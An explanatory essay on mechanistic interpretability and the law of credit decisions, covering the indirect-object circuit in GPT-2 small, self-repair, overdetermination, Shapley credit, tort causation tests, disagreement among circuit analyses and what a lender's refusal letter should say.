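*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors check how many true cases a feature catches and use interventions to find out whether absorption explains the misses. Auditors of a lender's model should run this check separately for each group of applicants. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis. It adds that different tests are needed to show that a feature predicts a property, that it steers the output, and that it mediates the model's own decision. A feature may accurately predict missed payments, and may lower scores when an analyst strengthens it, but have played no part in the refusal of a particular applicant.

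## Outcomes that many components produce together

To check whether a feature played a part in a refusal, an analyst would normally remove the feature and see whether the refusal stands. This test can miss a feature that did play a part, because the refusal can still stand if another component was enough by itself or if later components made up for the loss. Researchers found this problem in a language model that had to choose between two names.

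### The circuit that picks "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measured performance as the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

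A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", which name came before it |
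| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Look back at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
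| Backup name movers | 8 | Help to supply the name when the name movers are missing |

Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things, so these names describe only what the heads do on this task.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone. They took the replacement activity from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They looked for heads that directly affected the two names' scores, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They also used the weights to check that the name movers copy names. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the head's five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

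To test the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity from the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap. They also predicted that a second mention of Mary would cause errors if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, while an extra mention of John did not increase errors.

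The circuit failed a harder test. If it includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. IOI is still a standard test case, and in 2026 researchers used it to compare many analyses.

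### When the main heads are gone

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Other heads now had a strong direct effect on the output, and the researchers called the eight with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled name movers. The other four were a mixed group, including one that seemed to copy the subject.

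This compensation is known as self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured it on the same circuit with different sentences. Removing the name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. An analyst who tested each group alone would have missed nearly half of the damage.

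How important a head appears also depends on the direction of the test. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested one name mover, head 9 in layer 9. When they replaced its activity with activity from a three-name sentence, the gap fell by only 0.29. When they copied its normal activity into a run on the three-name sentence, the gap rose by 2.58. Both figures are correct, although the head looks minor in the first test and is the most important head in the model in the second.

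They also found that ablating all 144 heads reduced the gap by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit reduced it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. A head's contribution may therefore be undefined until the analyst specifies which other heads are present.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout does not explain every case. After they removed a middle attention layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

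Self-repair is less consistent in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word, and it sometimes more than made up for the missing head. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales the network's activity before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the total activity, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, without any other component taking over the missing head's job.

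### Backups or counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that become active when the main ones fail. To find them, they measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the name movers were gone. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. The ranking did less well elsewhere, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair across 12 tests on four groups of heads.

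Other results suggest that "dormant" is the wrong word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress the name that the model is about to give, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they hardly seem to be held in reserve.

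The newest account, from October, is *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers turned these neurons' signal down gradually, from its normal strength (a dose of 1), through neutral (0), to the signal for the opposite answer (−1). They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution to the verdict:

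Contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 components they could test, and the fitted lines correctly predicted results at doses left out of the fitting. These results don't fit a backup that switches on only after a failure, because its response would stay flat and then jump. For 52 of the 68 components, the slope was negative, meaning that the component opposed the main signal more strongly when that signal was stronger. The researchers call these components counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

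This can mislead anyone who assigns blame to components. Suppose one component pushes a credit network towards refusal and a second pushes back towards approval. Removing the first makes the second push back less, so the score hardly changes. An analyst who then called the second component a backup cause of the refusal would be wrong, because it favours approval. The evidence is narrow, since the main experiments cover one task and one word of output, but the gradual response is hard to explain by a simple backup switch.

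### Either component is enough

Redundancy is easier to see in a network with only two relevant components. Suppose the lender builds a new network in which component M is 1 if an applicant has missed payments, and component D is 1 if she has high debts. Otherwise they are 0. Later neurons combine them into a refusal signal that cannot rise above 1:

Refusal signal = ReLU(M + D) − ReLU(M + D − 1)

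Score = 0.5 − refusal signal

The lender lends if the score is above zero. An applicant with missed payments and high debts applies.

| Components left active | Refusal signal | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | 1 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| D only | 1 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| M only | 1 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | Lend |

Ablating either M or D alone does not change the refusal, so by this test neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. As *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains, the term normally covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the classic example of two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

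Mueller proposes adding components as well as removing them. If the analyst copies M = 1 into the case of an applicant with neither problem, the lender refuses. Copying in D = 1 has the same effect, so adding components identifies both causes. It would miss them if refusal required M and D together, because adding either one alone would change nothing. In that case, removing either one would reverse the decision.

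Mueller cautioned that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components' effects usually add up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since used both kinds of test on GPT-2 small. They found groups of connections in the IOI circuit where removing one had little effect but removing two had more. These groups mostly joined heads of the same class. Connections whose effects add up contributed much more to the output.

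### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, gives a component credit even when it was not necessary. The analyst starts with no components and adds them one at a time, noting how much each one changes the result. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n components, with v(S) as the result when only the components in set S are active, the value of component i is:

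φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Let v be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. There are two orders. If M comes first, it changes the result from 0 to 1 and D then adds nothing. If D comes first, D makes the change and M adds nothing. Each order has a weight of one half:

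φ for M = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

φ for D = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The Shapley formula divides credit for a refusal among the components, and their shares add up to the whole refusal. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the formula to neurons and shows that a neuron that never changes anything gets zero and that two neurons that always contribute equally get the same value. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the formula to divide credit among three channels inside an attention head.

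This split is fair, but M and D would also get one half each if refusal required both components. Removing either would then get the applicant her loan, so she needs to know which case applies to her. The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the network. Splitting D into card debt and car debt, either of which is enough for refusal, reduces M's share to one third. Exact calculation also soon becomes impractical, because the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million possible combinations.

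### How courts treat two sufficient causes

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). This test has the same form as ablation and gives the same answer, so neither M nor D counts as a cause under it.

Courts dealt with outcomes that had several causes long before neural networks existed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive may have merged with another fire before destroying the plaintiff's property. The railway argued that it should not be liable if the other fire would have done the damage anyway. Under that rule, two careless people could each avoid liability by blaming the other. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected it and held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage.

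The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, treats each of several acts as a cause of harm if each alone would have caused that harm at the same time. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, drafted by a group of scholars, contain a similar rule.

Richard Wright offered a more general test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), developing an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. The set containing M and the rest of the network, but not D, is sufficient for a refusal, and would not be sufficient without M. The same reasoning applies to D, so both are causes under the test.

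NESS also distinguishes overdetermination from cases where a backup never acted. Suppose someone poisons a man's tea, but a second person shoots him dead before the poison works. Only the shooter killed him, because the poison needed a living victim. Likewise, a component that would have caused a refusal only if another had failed did not cause the refusal that occurred. Real backup heads are harder to classify, because those in the IOI circuit were already contributing something before researchers removed the name movers.

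In a large network, perhaps no single component is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a dispute about insurance for businesses that closed during the pandemic. The government would have imposed the same restrictions even if any one case of COVID-19 had not occurred, but the Court treated all the cases known at the time as equal causes. It compared them to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. Under the NESS test, each person is also a cause, because each is a necessary member of some group just large enough to move the bus.

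This reasoning could implicate thousands of components. Tort law limits how far causation extends, and the *Restatement* excludes liability for a trivial contribution to a sufficient set. Interpretability researchers also use cut-offs to decide which components belong in a circuit, but they set them for research purposes, not to assign responsibility.

Courts don't always relax the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court rejected a longer sentence for the dealer, but left open whether the result would differ if the heroin alone had been enough to kill the man.

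Since 1991, US employment law has let a worker prove discrimination by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. An employer that proves it would have done so doesn't have to pay damages or hire the person, but a court can still declare a violation and award legal fees. So an employer that uses a neural network for hiring can't clear itself just by ablating a component that tracks sex and showing that it would still have rejected the applicant.

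### One lender, many components

A strong objection to applying any of these tests to components is that the law holds people and organisations responsible, and M and D are neither. The court in *Anderson* had to consider the second fire because someone other than the railway might have started it. Here M and D both belong to the lender. If the question is whether the applicant would have been refused without the lender's network, the lender can't avoid responsibility by showing that two parts of the network were each enough to cause the refusal.

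McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that normally produces it or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest that formal theories of actual causation may help. The question is useful to an engineer repairing the model, but a court can usually hold a lender liable for its model's output without answering it. For products such as drug pumps, the EU's presumptions of causation may also reduce what an injured person has to prove.

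The objection is weaker when different companies supply the components. Suppose M is an incorrect score from a credit agency and D comes from the lender's own model. The agency can say that the lender would have refused anyway, and the lender can blame the agency for part of the decision. This is much closer to two fires with two owners, and the companies may need evidence about how the scores combined.

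### What the letter should say

Even if liability is clear, the lender still has to give reasons. Changing one input at a time worked for the original loan network, but it does not work here. The applicant's debts and her missed payments are each enough for a refusal, so changing only one of them would not change the decision. If the lender reported only the results of these two changes, its report would be true but would make it look as if neither fact mattered.

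The lender should therefore test changes in combination. In a good explanation under the GDPR, the lender would tell the applicant that missed payments and high debts were each enough for a refusal, so she would have got the loan only if both had been different. If she contests the decision because the lender recorded the missed payments by mistake, she can have the record corrected under the GDPR, but the correction alone won't get her the loan.

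An American refusal notice should list both the applicant's debts and her missed payments, since the network scored both and neither can sensibly be called the only principal reason. But Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how the two combined. After reading the notice, she could pay off her debts, reapply and be refused again for the missed payments that the first notice had already mentioned.

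With more inputs, the lender can't test every combination. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but more than a trillion combinations. If changing any one input or any pair doesn't reverse the refusal, many small facts may have produced it together. The lender could still name the four that lowered the score most, and each would be a real factor, but the applicant might correct all four and be refused again.

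## Whether two analysts would file the same account

A supervisor who receives a component analysis from a lender may want to know whether a second competent analyst would have reached the same conclusion about the same network. If not, the supervisor has little reason to rely on either analysis.

### One stage, three scores

The repayment-risk stage of the original loan network had a faithfulness score of 0.64 for the refused applicant. The analyst got that figure by replacing whatever she left out with its average value across past applicants. She could also have used zero, or the values from the approved applicant's run.

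| Replacement values | Score with both stages replaced | Score with only the risk stage intact | Faithfulness of the risk stage | Decision with only the risk stage intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | Lend |
| Approved applicant's values | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.79 | Refuse |
| Zero | 0.5 | −1.8 | 2.09 | Refuse |

Suppose the lender accepts a circuit as an explanation only if its faithfulness is at least 0.75. An analyst who uses averages must then add the stability stage, and she reports that both stages produced the refusal. Her colleague, who uses the approved applicant's values, reports only the risk stage. They would disagree in the same way if they checked only whether the circuit still produced a refusal.

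Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that published scores for language models are just as sensitive. For the task of choosing between two names, they measured the gap between the names' scores in the circuit as a percentage of the gap in the full model.

To calculate it, an analyst has to decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
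- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection
- what to use as the replacement
- whether to interfere at every word or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to interfere with the circuit or with everything outside it

A second analyst could also choose a different metric. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

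They then retested the circuit that picks "Mary", which had originally scored 87%. The score rose substantially when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they took replacement activity from single sentences instead of an average, and when they interfered at every word. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave higher scores than averaging first.

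The score also varied from sentence to sentence. It was consistently higher when "John" came before "Mary" at the start, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average and still poorly describe how the model handled a particular sentence or applicant.

These choices can change which components belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each point in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only useful information that one of its connections carries is the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so an analyst who uses it has to include the connection in the circuit. An analyst who instead replaces the connection's activity with activity from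 another string can leave it out, because the positions are the same in both strings.

Miller and colleagues consider the choice of ablation part of the question. In the names task, zero ablation suits an analyst who wants to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. This is a good defence of the methods, but it means that the claim "these heads choose the name" is incomplete unless the analyst says how she tested it.

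The choice of data matters too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports experiments with a fast, approximate way of finding circuits on three tasks and three model designs. Drawing a new sample from the same data, or slightly changing the settings, often produced a substantially different circuit.

### When several circuits pass

An explanation is non-identifiable if other explanations pass the same tests. A simple example is the network in which either missed payments (M) or high debts (D) was enough for a refusal. Each component alone has a perfect faithfulness score, so one analyst could file "missed payments" and another "high debts".

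A completeness test would expose this problem, since the refusal survives the removal of either component. But stricter tests don't always leave a single explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several could meet the field's criteria at once. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the causes inside a network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

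One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it, rather than require a unique one. An engineer can work on that basis, but it is awkward for a supervisor, because two lenders with identical networks could file incompatible accounts and each could defend its own.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Ajay Mahale measured how often this would happen. In August 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity* reported the results for GPT-2 small on the names task. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst makes when searching for a circuit: the search method, the kind of ablation, the source of replacement activity, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the form of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. Mahale recorded the plan before the main experiment, in which he ran combinations of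 these options.

One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its Annex IV file. In the main version, written for a supervisor, the statement gave the circuit's dominant layers and how widely it spread through the model.

| Statement | Analyses | Share |
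|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 678 | 9.0% |

The two commonest statements contradict each other about where in the model the behaviour happens. Mahale summarised the disagreement with a flip rate, which is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n is the number that gave a particular statement, then:

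Flip rate = 1 − [sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements] / [N × (N − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts study the lender's network. Four blame the risk stage, three blame the stability stage and three blame both. The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, and N × (N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or about 0.73. This is the highest rate possible with ten analysts and three possible statements.

Mahale's flip rate was almost the same, at 73.2%. The highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%. Requiring everyone to use the same metric, the most influential single choice, reduced the rate only to 59.4%. No other choice accounted for more than about three percentage points, and the random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

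Mahale also tried a simpler statement that named only the circuit's layers, not how widely it spread. Among circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still named different layers. A separate version, for the person affected by a decision, focused on which part of the input mattered. Even when this version was at its vaguest, with only two possible forms, 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

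### A pass mark for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is good enough to file, called the filability criterion. The filer lists the analyses that a competent person could defend, with a published source for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The filer then runs the analyses and finds the share that gave the commonest statement. If the supervisor will tolerate a proportion α of dissenting analyses, the evidence passes when:

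Share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

To pass at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the most common statement must have a share of at least 95%, 90% and 80% respectively. Its share for the names circuit was 41.1%, which fails at all three tolerances. The ten loan analysts would also fail, because only four of them agree.

This appeals to a supervisor because nobody has to decide which method is correct. But the loosest pass mark, 80%, is rather generous. If 80% of many analyses give one statement and the other 20% all give a second, two analyses picked at random will disagree 32% of the time. At 95%, they will disagree at most about 10% of the time.

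### How much the result depends on bad circuits

Mahale studied one small model and one task, so the figures could be quite different for a credit model. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by August. No result seems to have appeared since.

The acceptance rule discarded 78% of the analyses that used one metric but only 0.3% of those that used another, and the second metric supplied more than half of the results. Over two thirds of the circuits that remained had either 10 connections or at least 5,000, out of 32,491 in the model. Those with at least 5,000 almost certainly all produced the statement "early layers, distributed", while most of the "late layers, sparse" statements evidently came from tiny circuits.

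The circuits with 10 connections produced the right names only about 51% of the time. A competent analyst would be unlikely to file a circuit that performs no better than chance, which makes the contradiction between early and late layers less alarming. But contradictions remain among larger circuits. When the statements included the circuit's spread, they differed for more than half of the pairs of circuits with 1,000 connections, and for more than half of the pairs with 2,000.

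The circuits still did better than randomly chosen ones of the same size. Mahale found that the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs for the circuits, against 42.3% for the random ones.

Two circuits can look different and still implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a model that has seen A B C D should complete a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens in the task were in the models' training data, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which an analyst could easily have reported as two mechanisms.

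But connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and the tests told the two apart. They didn't test for differences between features inside a component.

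In Mahale's study, the circuits didn't succeed on the same sentences, which suggests that the analysts weren't describing one mechanism from different angles. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on which sentences they got right, but two unrelated circuits would agree nearly as often. If two circuits each get a random 70% of sentences right, they will agree on about 58% of all sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

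This shows that the circuits were not interchangeable, but many were bad at the task, and we can't learn from bad circuits whether good ones share a mechanism. The largest circuits agreed on about 92% of sentences, mainly because they were nearly always right. Makou and colleagues' objection may therefore hold for the circuits a careful analyst would keep.

A supervisor who receives "early layers" from one provider and "late layers" from another still has a problem. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that turn up in most runs. They also recommend testing a circuit with only its own connections. The common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of its components made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

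### Three accounts of the same small network

Analysts can disagree even about a network with one hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another has the same result as a single reordering from those 120. Researchers trained small networks to output that single reordering when given the original two, an operation mathematicians call group multiplication. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs.

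Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then finds the reordering that matches the product. They offered four kinds of evidence:

- The network's outputs followed the pattern that this method predicts.
- Its first and last layers worked as tables for converting between reorderings and matrices.
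- Its neurons contained the product of the two matrices.
- Ablating the parts that the method needs destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort reorderings into groups called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given place. A neuron might be active only when that object is certainly not in that place. Twenty-five combinations of object and place are enough to identify the answer by elimination.

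Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest, except for a simple part of the network that tracks whether a reordering is odd or even. More surprisingly, they predicted that if the neurons work by elimination, turning negative totals into positive ones should help the network more than replacing them with zero. When they made this change, the network's error fell.

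Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams were right about individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network's weights come from a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For the five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The first team had noticed the matrices, and the second had noticed that many reorderings leave a given point in place.

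To test this, Wu and colleagues used each explanation to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an explanation is badly incomplete, the program can guarantee very little. They trained 100 networks, and the guarantees based on the elimination account were useless for all of them. The new account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 networks, and its program took about a third of the time needed to check every input. That program guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half.

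They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the elimination account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. An explanation can therefore pass a set of intervention tests and still be wrong about the network, so a supervisor shouldn't treat successful ablations as strong proof. A guarantee too weak to be useful isn't strong evidence against an explanation either, because the program may be too conservative.

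### Auditing the analysts

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs an auditing system. Peer reviewers had accepted the first two papers, and a hospital or bank that read only one would have had no warning of the other's conclusion. Wording is a more general problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes". These verbs can suggest that a component affects the output when the researchers found only a correlation.

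Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and where others can revise them at any time. They also want the community to turn what it learns there into guidelines, such as trying a method on a random network to check that it doesn't find a mechanism there too. Finally, they propose software that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that anyone relying on a claim is warned if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

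Biologists already have minimum reporting rules for some experiments, and doctors have a system for grading evidence, so the idea has precedents. But the platform doesn't exist yet, and it would depend on researchers checking work for little credit. Lan and colleagues also warn against trusting such a system before people have tested it in practice, and against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist. An analyst can follow every guideline and still have several defensible results to choose from.

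### The filer's interest in the choice

If one defensible analysis attributes a refusal to missed payments and another to the applicant's postcode, the lender has reasons to prefer the first and will probably file it. Even an honest analyst may stop looking once she has a result that seems sensible, and she will accept "missed payments" more readily than "postcode".

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied the same temptation in the choice of models. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, so a company can train many and keep one that gives the decision it wants. On four datasets, two about credit, this method could reverse the decisions for a large share of people.

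An auditor who gets the chosen model's code and training data won't notice anything wrong, because running the code produces exactly that model. The auditor would have to know about the models that the company discarded. Chou and colleagues found that auditors detect the trick only if the company also had to register its search plan in advance. By contrast, an auditor who only tests inputs and outputs can miss an edit to a finished model's weights that changes one person's result, but an auditor who sees the code and data will detect it.

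A lender choosing among explanations is in a very similar position. If it gives the supervisor the network, the software and every setting behind the analysis it filed, the supervisor can rerun that analysis and get the same circuit, but will not learn how many other analyses the lender tried. The supervisor may have only the lender's file, whereas in court the other side's expert can at least look for a rival result.

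Mahale's criterion helps because it requires the filer to report the whole range of results, but the filer still chooses which analyses to include. Suppose the lender in the earlier example wants to blame the risk stage, but only four of the ten analyses support that. It could repeat each of those four with five more random samples of prompts. If the results stay the same, 24 of the 30 analyses will support blaming the risk stage. That is exactly 80%, which is enough to pass at the loosest tolerance.

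Requiring the lender to combine every option with every other, as Mahale did, would prevent this trick. The lender could still leave out a metric that tends to give unwelcome results. To prevent that, the supervisor would have to set the list of analyses before the lender ran any of them.

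## Faithful mechanisms that gave no human reason

Suppose the supervisor sets the list of analyses, the lender runs them all, and every one leads to the same faithful circuit. The lender then knows what happened inside its network but may still have nothing to put in its letter to the refused applicant. Researchers have described several mechanisms in great detail without finding anything in them that an ordinary person would recognise as a reason.

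### Cause, reason and justification

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her could be asking for a cause, a reason or a justification. A cause is something that produced the refusal. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of it. A justification shows that the lender was entitled to refuse her.

Neuron B's value of 2.3 was a cause of the refusal. The three missed payments were both a cause and a reason, since people who have missed payments are more likely to miss others. The applicant's postcode was a cause, and perhaps a weak reason if borrowers in her district repay less often. To justify counting it, the lender would have to show that the law allows this, which no experiment on the network could establish.

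A good reason for a decision isn't always what caused it. A loan officer might refuse a man out of personal dislike and only afterwards find missed payments in his file. The missed payments are a reason to refuse the loan, but they didn't cause the refusal.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard. When people ask for an explanation of a decision, they observe, they generally mean the reasons or justifications for that outcome, not a description of how the decision-maker works in general. This suggests an argument against offering circuits as explanations:

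1. The law requires reasons or justifications.
2. Circuits describe causes.
3. No general rule turns a description of causes into a reason or a justification.
4. Therefore, a faithful circuit does not discharge the legal duty.

If this is right, making circuits more accurate won't help. But the premises are not equally strong.

### Whether the law wants causes after all

Regulation B requires a lender to name the factors its system actually scored. This is a demand for causes, which makes the regulation an awkward counterexample to the claim that the law requires reasons and not causes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice likewise required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A sensible reason that played no part in the decision would not satisfy either rule.

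The working definition that Doshi-Velez and Kortz adopt is also about cause and effect. A legal explanation, in their view, should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the outcome, by answering at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

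A lender can often answer all of these questions without examining the network's internals. So the law often requires causes, but they must be facts about the person or her case, stated in terms she can check.

The newest European duty, in the revised Consumer Credit Directive, fits this pattern and has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an online essay on the right to explanation, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness. The explanation must include the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. She has this right even when a loan officer signs the refusal, because the processing need only be involved in the assessment. She can also ask for a review, and the lender may then have to defend the decision as well as explain it.

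Justification tends to matter at that later stage. In a typical American civil case, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe it, the plaintiff presents evidence that a decision was wrong, and the defendant must then offer an innocent explanation or concede. Under strict liability, however, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the designer made the decision.

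### Officials don't describe their brains

Defenders of neural networks can point out that a loan officer need only cite three missed payments to justify a decision, not explain how their brain reached it. Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard for now, and expect this to be technically feasible in general, though sometimes burdensome.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban networks because their inner workings are obscure. But it doesn't strengthen the case for citing the circuit, because it shows that a decision-maker can give adequate reasons without describing a mechanism.

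It also somewhat overstates how reliable human explanations are. Doshi-Velez and Kortz cite psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. Courts tolerate this partly because they cannot rerun the officer's decision with one missed payment instead of three. The lender can do that with its network in a fraction of a second, so it has less excuse than the officer for giving a false reason.

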